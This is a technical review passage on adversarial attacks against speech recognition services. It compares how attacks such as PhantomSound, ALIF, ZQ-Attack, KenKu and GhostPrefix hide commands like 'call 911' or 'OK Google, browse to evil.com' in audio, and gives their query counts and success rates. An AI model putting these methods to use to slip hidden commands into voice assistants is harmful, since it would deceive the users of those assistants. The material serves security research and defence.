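All these searches need one recording that meets the attacker's condition and one that doesn't, because a border must lie between them. The gap stops a search when the attacker wants a transcript with words in it but can only produce recordings that get an empty transcript.

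### The same search without a gap

If the gap were the main difficulty, decision-only attacks should work well on an audio system that always returns a result. In *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, TruMix, which detects synthetic speech and synthetic background sound and assigns every recording to one of eight categories. They took 2,000 recordings with synthetic parts that TruMix had classified correctly and used HopSkipJump to try to make them pass as authentic. An evasion counted as valid only if the recording kept more than 80% of its words and of its similarity to the original voice, and had an SNR of at least 20 dB.

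| Queries | Wanted label | Mean SNR | Words preserved | Valid evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | −1.2 dB | 2% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 4.0 dB | 13% | 5.25% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 9.0 dB | 24% | 9.75% |

With 100 queries, HopSkipJump got the wanted label every time, but the average perturbation was more powerful than the recording. It used nearly all the remaining queries to make the perturbation quieter, which after 5,000 queries still had about an eighth of the recording's power. So most of the difficulty remains when there is no gap. On the five speech-to-text services, HopSkipJump reached an average of 6.3 dB with up to 30,000 queries, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the lower figure to gaps.

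The share of valid evasions probably understates the attack's strength. The researchers measured how well the words were preserved by running a recogniser on the attacked recording and comparing its output with what the speaker said. In their white-box test, recordings with a barely audible perturbation (45 dB) scored only 61% on this measure, so the recogniser had probably misheard many of them before the attack. Even with full access to TruMix, at most 27% of attacks met all the conditions. The decision-only attack, which used only the label, reached more than a third of that figure.

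## How do attackers get from one command's region to another's?

An attacker who has a recording of "stop" and wants the transcript "backward" can cross between the two commands' regions in steps, provided that the service returns some words after each step. PhantomSound, which Guo and colleagues built after their mixture of the two commands failed, does this by passing through transcripts that increasingly resemble "backward". Other attackers avoid the crossing. Some change the features of speech instead of the samples of a recording, and others do the whole search on their own models and send the target nothing until the attack is ready.

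### Through other transcripts

Guo and colleagues thought that two commands lie too far apart for a faint perturbation to bridge. PhantomSound therefore adds one short fragment of speech at a time, together with a little noise, and submits the result. If the transcript is now closer to the target, the attack keeps the fragment and adds the next one on top of it. Otherwise it discards the fragment and tries another. In their example, the transcripts run

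"stop" → "stopwhat" → "stalk what" → "back what" → "backward".

PhantomSound measures closeness to the target by character error rate. "Backward" has eight letters, so each edit adds 0.125. "Stopwhat" has only the "w" in the right place, which leaves seven letters to change. It is unclear whether the attack counts spaces, so the table gives both versions.

| Transcript | Edits, counting spaces | Error rate | Edits, ignoring spaces | Error rate |
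|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 8 | 1.0 | 8 | 1.0 |
| (empty) | 8 | 1.0 | 8 | 1.0 |
| stopwhat | 7 | 0.875 | 7 | 0.875 |
| stalk what | 7 | 0.875 | 6 | 0.75 |
| back what | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.375 |
| backward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty transcript scores the same as "stop", so it doesn't indicate which direction to search. At the start, PhantomSound discards a fragment that produces an empty transcript, just as it discards one that leaves the transcript at "stop". Once the transcript is "back what", an empty one scores worse, so the attack discards that fragment too. Each empty transcript wastes a query but doesn't misdirect the search, which can continue as long as some other fragment produces better words.

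If spaces count, one step in the example doesn't lower the error rate, because "stalk what" is no closer to "backward" than "stopwhat" was. The published algorithm keeps a fragment only when the error rate falls, so it would reject that step. If spaces didn't count, it would accept every step.

Guo and colleagues say that each intermediate transcript has a region next to the previous one. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that rejected audio surrounds every command, unless text like "stopwhat" doesn't count as a command. The attack doesn't settle the question, because PhantomSound adds each fragment of 50 to 300 milliseconds all at once. If a thin gap lay between "stop" and "stopwhat", the search would miss it. Gradually raising the volume of a successful fragment from zero would show whether the two regions touch.

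The fragments are also less closely tied to the target than the description of the method suggests. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker breaking "backward" into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, but for their experiments they took one-word commands from 200 speakers, removed the silence and cut the rest at random into 453 clips. The search therefore has to find useful fragments by trial and error, guided only by the error rate.

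Once the service returns the target transcript, PhantomSound no longer needs the intermediate ones. It then makes the perturbation fainter with a yes-or-no search based closely on HopSkipJump. The main difference is that PhantomSound estimates a useful direction once and keeps moving that way until it loses the target transcript, while HopSkipJump makes a new estimate after every step. PhantomSound reports that earlier searches of this kind typically needed about 5,000 queries per example.

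### What PhantomSound achieved

On services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, an untargeted example took about 300 queries and a targeted one about 1,500. With one-second recordings, the queries would have cost $0.12 and $0.60 on Google's service. A targeted example took about ten minutes on Google's service but nine hours on Amazon's, where each query took 26 seconds.

Many of the untargeted successes, such as "yeah" for "yes" or "write" for "right", would make little difference to a voice assistant. A few reversed the meaning. For "right", Amazon's service returned "wrong" and Microsoft's returned "no".

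These are the numbers of queries for the targeted attacks on longer commands that Guo and colleagues list:

| Original | Target | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn right | turn left | 1,895 | 1,128 | 1,421 | 1,487 |
| kitchen lights off | kitchen lights on | 1,754 | 857 | 933 | 1,377 |
| call mom | call 911 | failed | 1,421 | 1,125 | failed |
| read my message | delete my message | 2,342 | 1,520 | 1,436 | 1,781 |

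Every pair differs by a single word, so the attack starts with most of the target transcript already in place. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PhantomSound can't substantially change very long sentences and may fail for an arbitrary pair of recording and target. They suggest repeating the attempt with other fragments, which would require more queries.

The two failures on "call 911" may come from how the attack measures progress. "Call mom" is three edits away from "call 911". If a fragment made the service return "call nine", the sound would be closer to the target, but the text would be four edits away, so the search would discard the fragment. A service that writes numbers as words could never return the target. Guo and colleagues don't say how each service wrote numbers, so this is a guess.

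Overall, 68% of PhantomSound's targeted attacks succeeded, compared with 100% for Occam. PhantomSound starts from the original command and may never reach the target region, while Occam starts inside it. PhantomSound used about 95% fewer queries, but that figure is hard to interpret because Occam uses its queries to make the perturbation fainter. A fair comparison would need both attacks to stop at the same loudness, and the published one gives only queries and success rates.

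The perturbations were probably not very faint. Guo and colleagues treat a distortion of 10, measured as the sum of the squared samples, as unnoticeable because two volunteers didn't notice it over a monitor's loudspeaker. In a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, that distortion corresponds to a typical amplitude of √(10/16,000) = 0.025, on a scale where the maximum is 1. By comparison, no sample in the static-like sound that silenced Whisper exceeded an amplitude of 0.02.

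A perturbation made for one speaker partly works on others. Guo and colleagues took four perturbations made for one man's commands, including one that turned "stop" into "backward", and added them to recordings of the same commands by 50 other men and 50 women. The service returned the attacker's chosen word for more than half of the men but fewer than 40% of the women. It returned some wrong transcript for 98% of the men and 74% of the women.

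*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) also uses wrong transcripts to guide its search, but compares them with the target by pronunciation instead of spelling. By this measure, "call nine" would count as progress towards "call 911". The attack uses a generative model to speak the same sentence with different prosody (pitch, rhythm and syllable lengths) until the recogniser returns the attacker's text. It adds no other sound to the recording. Its average success rate on five recognisers was 84.9%. An empty transcript has no pronunciation, so it would give this search as little guidance as it gives PhantomSound.

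### Distorting speech from the inside

Changing a single audio sample makes almost no difference to a listener or a recogniser, so *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches in a space that is closer to language. It uses text-to-speech software, which does a recogniser's job in reverse. The software first turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what to say. It then uses the embedding to compute a spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band at each moment. A program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound.

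ALIF starts with the text of the target command and changes its embedding so that the spectrogram differs as much as possible from the normal one. A second term in the loss keeps the length of the speech about the same. The attack also weakens the low frequencies and adds noise to the spectrogram. It then sends the distorted versions to the service and keeps the most distorted one that the service still transcribes as the command.

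ALIF's search never crosses from one command's region to another's. Like Occam, it begins inside the target region, but it only has to move away from clear speech, not towards a benign recording. The attacker also has the text-to-speech model and can compute gradients on it, so the service is needed only to check results. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reduction in queries to searching close to the decision boundary, based on a theory of the boundary's shape called the dimpled manifold model. ALIF's easier goal may explain much of the reduction.

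They tested ten commands and two other sentences on services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. An attempt took about 35 queries on average and at most 50. With the best settings, 46 of the 48 combinations of phrase and service (95.8%) succeeded. The success rate averaged about 91% over all settings and was lowest for Microsoft's service, at 81%. When the only query came at the end of the search, about a third succeeded. In a test with 20 new commands, 79 of 80 combinations worked with up to 50 queries, and a quarter worked with one query.

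The figure of 35 queries is the average for a single attempt, though. Cheng and colleagues made ten attempts per command and selected the best, so each command took about 350 queries, still far below the limit of 30,000 for Occam.

ALIF may be an attack that rejection does obstruct. Cheng and colleagues could not produce good examples against Google's service but found Amazon's comparatively easy to attack. When they added noise to 200 audiobook sentences, Amazon's transcripts held up well, while Google's became worse than those of the other four services they tested. They suggest that a recogniser that tolerates noise also tolerates ALIF's distortion, so the attacker can distort the command more. This fits Guo and colleagues' observation that Google's service refused unclear input while Amazon's always returned text. If a service returns nothing as speech gets less clear, ALIF has to stop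 while people can still understand the command. However, wrong words would stop it just as early, and the noise test doesn't show whether Google's service returned wrong words or no text.

### Is garbled speech still a small perturbation?

Most attacks on recognisers measure the size of the perturbation as its distance from an innocent recording. ALIF has no such recording. The only natural point of comparison is a clear version of the command, and the attack moves as far from that as possible. It limits how much the embedding changes, but only because a larger change would lose the transcript. ALIF's output is therefore not a small perturbation in the usual sense, and an SNR would not show whether the attack is hidden. The output has more in common with the garbled commands of 2015 and 2016.

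Whether people fail to understand the distorted commands is less certain than how often the attacks succeed. Cheng and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate 32 distorted commands from 0 (completely incomprehensible) to 4 (completely understandable) and to write down what they heard. The average score was 1.0, and the volunteers got 80% of the words wrong. The five native English speakers gave an average score of 1.7 and got 55% wrong. Several reviewers found the samples "easily intelligible", according to a summary of the reviews published with the paper.

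Changing the embedding hid the words more than changing the spectrogram did. In a separate test with five commands, volunteers gave an average score of 2.1 when the attack changed only the embedding, and 3.0 when it changed only the spectrogram. This supports the idea of searching close to language, at least for making speech hard to understand.

Garbled speech could still help an attacker where people expect bad sound. Cheng and colleagues imagine a video whose soundtrack seems to stutter because of a poor connection, while the automatic subtitles show an offensive sentence. They took recordings made to attack the speech services and tried them on the same companies' subtitling tools. Five of ten worked on Microsoft's tool and five of eleven on iFlytek's.

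*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, from June 2026, also searches in the features of speech but keeps the words clear to listeners. Its attack takes an ordinary recording x, extracts features E(x) with a speech network called WavLM, changes them slightly and has a vocoder V rebuild the sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), where the size of δ is at most a tenth of the size of E(x).

Here δ is a change to the features rather than a sound. The attack computes δ using gradients from Whisper-small to make the correct transcript less likely. Additional terms in the objective penalize jitter and high-frequency noise.

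The attack raised Whisper-small's word error rate on audiobook sentences from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same recordings produced error rates of 53% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two CTC recognisers, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, although the attack had used neither these three models' parameters nor their transcripts. Rebuilding the audio with the vocoder, without trying to fool a recogniser, gave an error rate of only 6.6%, so the vocoder did not cause the large increase. People who transcribed the altered recordings got 5.47% of the words wrong. Ten volunteers compared altered recordings with the originals and heard no difference in 86% of the pairs.

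This perturbation changes the features only slightly and is hard to hear, but it may change the samples a lot. A vocoder generates a new waveform, which can sound the same as the original while differing from it at nearly every instant. Measures like SNR compare the two waveforms sample by sample, so the SNR could be low even when the change is barely audible.

However, the attack is untargeted. It pushes recordings out of the correct transcript's region without controlling where they end up, so it doesn't show that an attacker could reach a specific command this way.

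### Working on other people's models

An attacker who never queries the service can't use its transcripts to adjust the recording step by step. Instead, the attacker can make a recording that many other recognisers transcribe as the target command and hope that the service does the same.

In *KenKu*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) mostly do without a recogniser. They compute a compact summary of the energy in each frequency band, which many recognisers use as their input, and adjust a recording until its summary resembles that of the spoken target command. A second term in the loss controls how the result sounds, which should be like noise in one version of the attack and close to a song in the other. The attacker queries the service only to balance the two terms and to check the results. Once the attacker has found the balance for a service, it works for other commands too.

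Wu and colleagues report that all ten of their commands worked on five services, including Google's, in both versions. But when another team repeated the song version a year later, none of its ten commands worked on Alibaba's service, possibly because Alibaba had updated it.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced ZQ-Attack in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They take a song and add a synthetic voice that speaks the target command, as quietly as possible while four openly available recognisers still transcribe it. They then refine the added sound using gradients from all four. Two of the recognisers are convolutional networks, which pick up local detail well, and two are transformers, which take in more context. Refining on one model at a time could undo what worked on the others, so each step also accounts for the changes computed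 for the models before it. The attack keeps versions that all four transcribe as the target.

Fang and colleagues compared it with Occam and the song version of KenKu on ten commands. The last column is based on 38 people who listened over headphones, and listened again if they heard speech the first time.

| Attack | Queries | Microsoft | Tencent | Alibaba | OpenAI | Mean SNR | Commands recognised by listeners |
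|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 30,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 dB | 54.7% |
| KenKu | a few | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 12.7 dB | 70.0% |
| ZQ-Attack | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 21.9 dB | 22.6% |

At 21.9 dB, ZQ-Attack's perturbations had about a ninth of the power of Occam's relative to the original recording. Listeners still reported speech in the background 46% of the time with headphones and 15% of the time with a laptop's loudspeakers. ZQ-Attack also succeeded with 20 more commands on the same four services, and with all ten original commands on Whisper large-v3.

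A success here means that at least one of the recordings made for a command worked. An attacker who sends no queries can't know which one. Fang and colleagues also counted individual recordings on 16 openly available recognisers, and on average 65% produced the target. That is closer to the odds for an attacker with a single try. They did not test Google's service.

ZQ-Attack probably succeeds partly because the recording actually contains the command. Before any refinement, the attack is a mixture of two sounds, such as "stop" and "backward", and four recognisers already transcribe the quieter one. With only one model used throughout the process, the average success rate was still 81%, compared with 99% for two models and 100% for four. Using four models instead of one also made the perturbation about 5 dB fainter.

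Among the 16 recognisers, recordings transferred better to those that made fewer errors on ordinary speech, which supports the same conclusion. Fang and colleagues suggest that a more capable system picks up fainter traces of the command. The older Jasper and QuartzNet needed perturbations at about 13 dB, while the largest Whisper model responded at 24 dB. Some of the other recognisers were larger versions of the models used to build the attack, which would also have helped, but the attack was not built with Whisper.

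## What shape are the regions around ordinary and adversarial audio?

Researchers can't draw a region in a space of 100,000 dimensions, so they probe it by following a straight line away from a recording, adding noise, mapping a plane, or trying one perturbation on thousands of recordings. Some of their results are weaker evidence about the regions' shape than they seem, because they mostly reflect where an attack happened to stop.

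### Two lines out of one recording

Carlini and Wagner measured the CTC loss for the target phrase along two straight lines from the same original recording. One line follows the sign of the gradient, as in the single-step method that had failed to produce chosen phrases. The other leads to an adversarial example that their full attack had already found.

Close to the original, the loss falls faster along the gradient line, but it soon levels off and the line never reaches the target. The loss keeps falling along the other line, and DeepSpeech outputs the target phrase only once the loss is below 10, which corresponds to a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A phrase with such a low probability can still be the output because the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other texts.

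If the loss were a linear function of the sound, the gradient line would never level off. Carlini and Wagner attribute the curvature to the frequency analysis and to the many rounds of computation in DeepSpeech's recurrent network. They conclude that local linearity, a common explanation for adversarial images, doesn't explain targeted attacks on speech.

Untargeted attacks can require a much smaller change to the audio than targeted ones, since they only have to leave a region rather than reach a chosen one. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022) found that a single step changed more than 40% of the text 29% of the time on DeepSpeech and 39% of the time on DeepSpeech2. Nafez and colleagues still use a linear approximation in the theory behind their untargeted attacks, but their experiments don't test it because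 the attack takes many steps and computes a new gradient at each.

Carlini and Wagner plotted losses along the line from the original audio to the adversarial example. Somewhere on that line, DeepSpeech stops outputting the original phrase, and somewhere later it starts outputting the target. They didn't plot transcripts, so the curve doesn't show whether DeepSpeech outputs other words in between or nothing at all.

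### A narrow region, or a point near the edge?

Carlini and Wagner also found that random noise can destroy an adversarial example even when the noise is too weak to change the transcript of a normal recording. Their attack keeps lowering the cap on the perturbation until it can find no solution, so the example ends as close to the original as the attack can get it, just inside the border of the target's region. A point there would be equally fragile even if the region were huge, so this fragility doesn't show that the region is narrow there.

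A clip's distance from the border strongly affects how it reacts to noise. Adding noise with a typical sample value of 100 to a five-second clip of 80,000 samples moves the clip a total distance of about 100 × √80,000 ≈ 28,000, but only about 100 in any one fixed direction. If the nearest border is flat and 1,000 away, the noise has practically no chance of pushing the clip across, while a calculated perturbation of the same size could move it 28 times as far as needed. If the border is only 10 away, the noise will push the clip across almost half the time. An ordinary recording and an adversarial example can therefore react very differently to noise even if their regions are equally large.

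Carlini and Wagner's remedy supports this explanation. They optimised a perturbation so that it still worked under added noise at −30 dB, but this made it about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. So the target's region contains points where such noise doesn't change the transcription, and an attacker can reach them by moving farther from the original audio.

### Mapping a plane

Zong and colleagues mapped the region around a recording in two dimensions. One axis is the gradient of the loss for the system's current transcript, which is the direction in which that transcript becomes less likely fastest. The other is a random direction perpendicular to it. They moved the recording to each point on a 128 × 128 grid along these axes and transcribed it there.

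They plotted both the loss and the number of edits between the new transcript and the one at the centre, with the edit count divided by the length of the central transcript. A recogniser has no fixed list of labels to colour in, and giving every transcript its own colour would make "paper" and "papers" look as different as two unrelated sentences.

Both values change little around correctly transcribed speech, but around a targeted adversarial example they change sharply with even a slight move in the plane. Untargeted examples fall between the two. The patterns were similar for DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech2.

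To test whether the patterns could reveal an attack, Zong and colleagues reduced each map to eight numbers: the change in loss and the edit distance after one step in each of the four directions. They fitted an anomaly detector to ordinary speech only, so it had never seen an attack. It then judged 150 recordings of each kind for each recogniser. These are the shares that it flagged as adversarial:

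| Recording | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 100% | 100% |
| Untargeted attack, many steps | 80% | 86% |
| Untargeted attack, single step | 57% | 22% |
| Ordinary speech, transcribed correctly | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary speech, transcribed wrongly | 4% | 8% |
| Speech with random noise | 6% | 5.3% |

The last three rows show false alarms. The detector rarely flagged ordinary speech that the system had transcribed wrongly, so a wrong transcript doesn't by itself mean the surroundings are steep. The steepness seems to come from how the attack searches. A single-step attack doesn't search for the smallest perturbation that works, so its examples probably end up farther from a border, which would explain why the detector misses so many of them.

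The measure exaggerates the contrast for targeted attacks because the attackers' phrases were short. "Power off", for example, has nine characters including the space. If a small move brings back an original sentence of 50 characters, the edit distance is at least 41, or more than 4.5 times the length of "power off". An ordinary recording of the same sentence scores only 1 even if its transcript disappears completely. Part of the perfect detection rate may therefore be due to the length of the target phrases rather than the shape of their regions.

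Zong and colleagues also tried to build a targeted example with stable transcripts around it. They optimised the recording together with shifted copies of itself until every copy gave a transcript within two edits of the target. The resulting map looked like that of ordinary speech, even when they changed the random axis. But the perturbation was at −11.2 dB, with a peak more than a quarter as high as the speech's, and it was visible in the spectrogram. They made only one example, but like Carlini and Wagner's noise-resistant examples, it suggests that a region can have a stable interior that quiet attacks never reach.

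Readers can learn little about the gap from the maps, because their edit distances can't distinguish an empty transcript from a wrong sentence of similar length. Publishing the transcripts behind the maps would let readers tell the two apart.

### One sound for many recordings

Each perturbation described so far was made for one recording. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for a single perturbation that would cause errors in the transcript of almost any recording. Their method goes through 5,000 clips. Whenever a clip's transcript is still less than half wrong, the method calculates a small addition that would make the transcript worse, adds it to the shared perturbation, and limits the result to a maximum amplitude. The final perturbation lasts about nine seconds, and the attacker cuts it or pads it with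 silence to fit each clip.

They counted an attack as successful if the character error rate exceeded 50%. They trained the perturbation on DeepSpeech, then added it to clips it had not been trained on and also tried it on a second recogniser, based on a network called WaveNet:

| Mean level of the perturbation | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
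| −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

Even at −42 dB, the perturbation worked on 56% of clips according to the paper's table, or 65% according to its text. Random noise with the same peak worked far less often.

This result says something about how the borders around different recordings are oriented. Suppose that the nearest border is flat, that it lies at distance d, and that w is the direction of the shortest way there. A perturbation δ crosses it if

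δ · w > d,

where δ · w is the distance that δ travels in direction w. If w pointed in an unrelated random direction for every recording, no faint δ could satisfy this for most of them, because two random directions in 150,000 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. The borders around different recordings must therefore face partly the same way. Neekhara and colleagues call these "geometric correlations", a hypothesis they take from earlier work on images.

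The average character error rate at −32 dB was 111%, so the perturbation pushed at least some clips into the regions of other, longer texts rather than into the gap.

A newer attack puts the sound in front of the speech instead of on top of it. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) trained reusable prefixes of about one second for 13 open recognisers, with a separate prefix for each recogniser and goal. In one mode, the prefix makes the system write "Give me a wrong answer" and then transcribe the speaker as usual. This worked on an average of 97.6% of test recordings, with an 8.2% error rate in the rest of the transcript. In another mode, the prefix replaces the whole transcript with "OK Google, browse to evil.com". This worked on 84% to nearly 100% of recordings, depending on the model. The published results average 94.4%, though the abstract gives 93.4%.

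Liu and colleagues tested the second mode only on eight models that produce text one token at a time. This mode makes the decoder stop early, like the sound that silences Whisper, but only after it has output the attacker's phrase. A one-second prefix has much less influence on the later output of a CTC recogniser, which has no end token.

An adversarial region can be very large in some directions, so it is misleading to call it narrow. When the first second of a recording is the prefix and the rest is ordinary speech, the transcript is nearly always the same, whatever the speaker says. The region of "OK Google, browse to evil.com" therefore contains recordings of very different speech, even if a small change to the prefix would lead out of it.

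The only goal of a third mode is to make the transcript as wrong as possible. On the six Whisper models, the average word error rate was between 99.7% and 103.4%. The prefix may often have silenced Whisper, but the error rates alone can't show this.

### Removing the faint parts of speech

Attackers can also cross a region's border without gradients or a search through thousands of samples. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, split a recording into components, removed the weakest ones and put the rest back together. In one version, the components are frequencies, and the perturbation is the removed part of the speech with its sign reversed. A binary search finds how much to remove in at most 15 queries.

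The title comes from an altered recording of "No Evil" that a recogniser transcribed as "Kenansville". In tests on single words with five recognisers, including two from Google, the attack eventually caused errors in at least 85% of cases while the words stayed intelligible. Altering one speech sound in a sentence, about 31 milliseconds on average, could also cause errors in the words after it. Vowels were the most vulnerable to the frequency version of the attack.

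In a listening test over the phone, 61 people transcribed altered speech correctly 90% of the time and unaltered speech 98% of the time. The researchers report no significant difference because they had set a strict threshold of p < 0.01. The result was p = 0.024, which many other researchers would count as significant, so the attack may make speech slightly harder for people to understand.

Abdullah and colleagues argue that the attack works because recognisers have learned to depend on faint components of speech that people ignore. This means the border around ordinary speech is close in a direction that anyone can work out from the recording itself.

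This attack also provides some of the most direct evidence about where the gap lies. Google's service returned no transcript for 20% of 266 sentences altered this way. When the researchers removed more from the audio, the transcripts sounded less like the original and recognisers often returned nothing, although the researchers could still understand the speech. A service's gap can therefore lie close to intelligible speech from a single speaker, even when the audio contains no second command.

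The order of these outcomes matters for the claim that rejected audio surrounds every command. If a recording's transcript changes from the right words to similar wrong ones and only then disappears, the region of the right words borders the regions of those wrong words in this direction, and the gap begins farther out. Abdullah and colleagues describe such a tendency across their experiments, but they don't list one recording's transcripts at increasing levels of removal, which would take perhaps a dozen queries per recording.

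### When two models make the same mistake

An adversarial example that transfers is a point where two models' regions overlap. Write R_A(t) for the set of recordings that model A transcribes as t, and R_B(t) for the same set in model B. A targeted example transfers if

x + δ lies in R_A(t) ∩ R_B(t),

the part that the two regions have in common. An untargeted example only has to lie outside both models' regions for the correct transcript, which is a far easier condition because it allows the two models to make different mistakes.

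Targeted attacks have often failed to reach the region that models share. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) notes that most papers on gradient-based audio attacks didn't test transfer, and that the attacks mostly failed to transfer in those that did, whereas transfer is routine for images. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: the type of input, MFCC (a common way of summarising frequencies), recurrent networks, the type of output, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the sequence. A plausible geometric explanation for the last two is that larger vocabularies and longer sequences allow more possible transcripts, which gives a second model more ways to miss the target by one letter.

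*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that similarity between models matters most for transfer. It suggests that earlier examples fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that sturdier ones would transfer better. Its evidence includes CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. After its developers made the examples resistant to random noise, the examples transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek's service. Noise can push an example near a border out of its region, so examples that resist noise probably lie deeper inside. That would help them transfer, because an example just inside one model's region is probably outside another's if the borders differ slightly, while an example deep inside has a better chance of being in both.

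Targeted examples generally fail to transfer between recognisers, but *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that they do transfer between recognisers that learned from unlabelled speech before they learned to transcribe. ZQ-Attack's success on commercial services is a weaker exception because its recordings contain the spoken command.

For untargeted attacks, transfer depends heavily on how closely the models are related. In *Time Shuffle* (2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues cut each speech sound into three pieces and shuffled the pieces. People couldn't understand the result, but wav2vec 2.0 still got about 80% of the words right. They concluded that recognisers rely mainly on very short stretches of sound. Their attack therefore computes gradients on both the original and shuffled copies, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on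 the exact order of sounds in one recording.

Nafez and colleagues studied more closely related models. Organisations often take a public recogniser and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and then keep the new version private. The attackers compute the perturbation on the public version and never query the private one. The table sets both studies side by side:

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
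|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | the same model | 2.0% | 170% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Conformer | 2.0% | 24.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | CRDNN | 2.9% | 26.3% |
| Public models | their fine-tuned versions | 16.4% | 92.6% |

The first three rows are for Deng and colleagues' attack on English, and the last is an average over four models and three other languages, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The contrast is still large, with fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of new speech leaving most of the vulnerable directions in place, while a different architecture shares far fewer of them. Shuffling improved on an ordinary repeated-step attack, which reached 12.4% on Conformer and 15.8% on CRDNN, but its results were still far below 170%.

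The Kenansville study also estimates transfer rates in a table. The researchers compared how much distortion each model withstood on average and assumed that a recording distorted at least that much would fool it. They didn't test one model's examples on another. By this estimate, examples made for Google's phone model would transfer to the other four recognisers 42% to 87% of the time, while examples made for DeepSpeech would transfer 3% to 31% of the time. If the assumption is right, the regions tend to be nested rather than partly overlapping. The sturdier model's region for a word extends farther in the direction of removal, so a recording that leaves it has usually left the weaker model's region already.

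### Why is the border so close?

ALIF, the attack that distorts commands inside text-to-speech software, relies on a theory from image recognition. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and Melamed (2021) start from the observation that natural images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional surface, called the image manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. They argue that during training, the decision boundary first moves quickly from a random orientation to very close to the manifold, then slowly forms shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side.

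If this is right, every natural image lies close to the border, and the short path across it leads off the manifold. That would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and why they look like noise rather than the other class. Perturbations that stay on the manifold have very different properties. Shamir and Melamed support the model with experiments on artificial data and images.

Cheng and colleagues use the model to explain why adversarial recordings stop working after a company updates its recogniser. When the recogniser is trained on new data, its boundary goes through both phases again and settles into new dimples around the new examples, which may leave an old adversarial recording on the wrong side. This explanation is plausible, but the recordings could stop working even without dimples. A quiet adversarial recording lies just inside a boundary, so almost any small shift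 of that boundary can leave it outside, however the boundary formed.

The model also supports ALIF's design less than Cheng and colleagues suggest. They conclude that an attacker should search the space of language features because they place the decision boundary there. In Shamir and Melamed's model, the boundary lies in the space of the images themselves, and the short path across it leaves the manifold. Text-to-speech software produces speech-like sounds, so a search through its features probably stays closer to the manifold of natural speech, where the model gives no reason to expect a short path across the boundary.

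Zong and colleagues cite a rival explanation, from work on images by Tsipras and colleagues and by Ilyas and colleagues, that the cause lies in the data. Recordings and images contain "non-robust features", patterns that are weakly related to the correct label and that a small perturbation can change. A model that uses them becomes more accurate but also easier to fool. The Kenansville attack fits this explanation well, because it removes faint components that help recognisers but whose loss people don't notice.

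If the weakness came only from patterns in the data, models trained on the same data should share most of it. The three recognisers in Deng and colleagues' test were all trained on the same collection of audiobooks, yet perturbations made for one lost most of their effect on the others. Network design must matter as well, at least for how a given attack leaves the original region. Neither account deals specifically with gaps, since both concern classifiers that always give an answer.

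### One piece or several?

A region is path-connected if someone can move between any two of its points without leaving it. Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, asked whether an image classifier has one such region per label or many scattered pieces. They took two images with the same label and tried to join them:

1. Check the straight line between the two images. If the label stays the same all the way, the path is complete.
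2. If not, take the midpoint of the line and move it into the region.
3. Repeat the procedure for each half.

The result is a path made of straight segments. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) reports such paths between images of the same class, for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This is good evidence that many images in a class lie in one connected piece. The search can't rule out small separate pieces elsewhere, because it only tests the pairs that someone chose.

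*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that every decision region of a network is connected if no hidden layer is wider than the input and the layers narrow towards the output. The function applied at each unit must also be continuous, always increasing, and able to output any real value. These conditions exclude many practical networks, including any that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

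The proof doesn't carry over to speech-to-text systems, whose transcripts depend on a decoder as well as a network. In a CTC system with greedy decoding and two frames, the region of "a" combines three sets of recordings, those with the alignments aε, εa and aa. Each set could be connected while the combined region is not. The region could also be connected when one of the sets is not, because another set could join its separate pieces.

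*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) reports evidence that image classifiers' decision regions are simply connected, meaning that each region is in one piece and any closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. A disc is simply connected, but a ring is not, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. The paper notes that the loops tested don't represent the whole input space.

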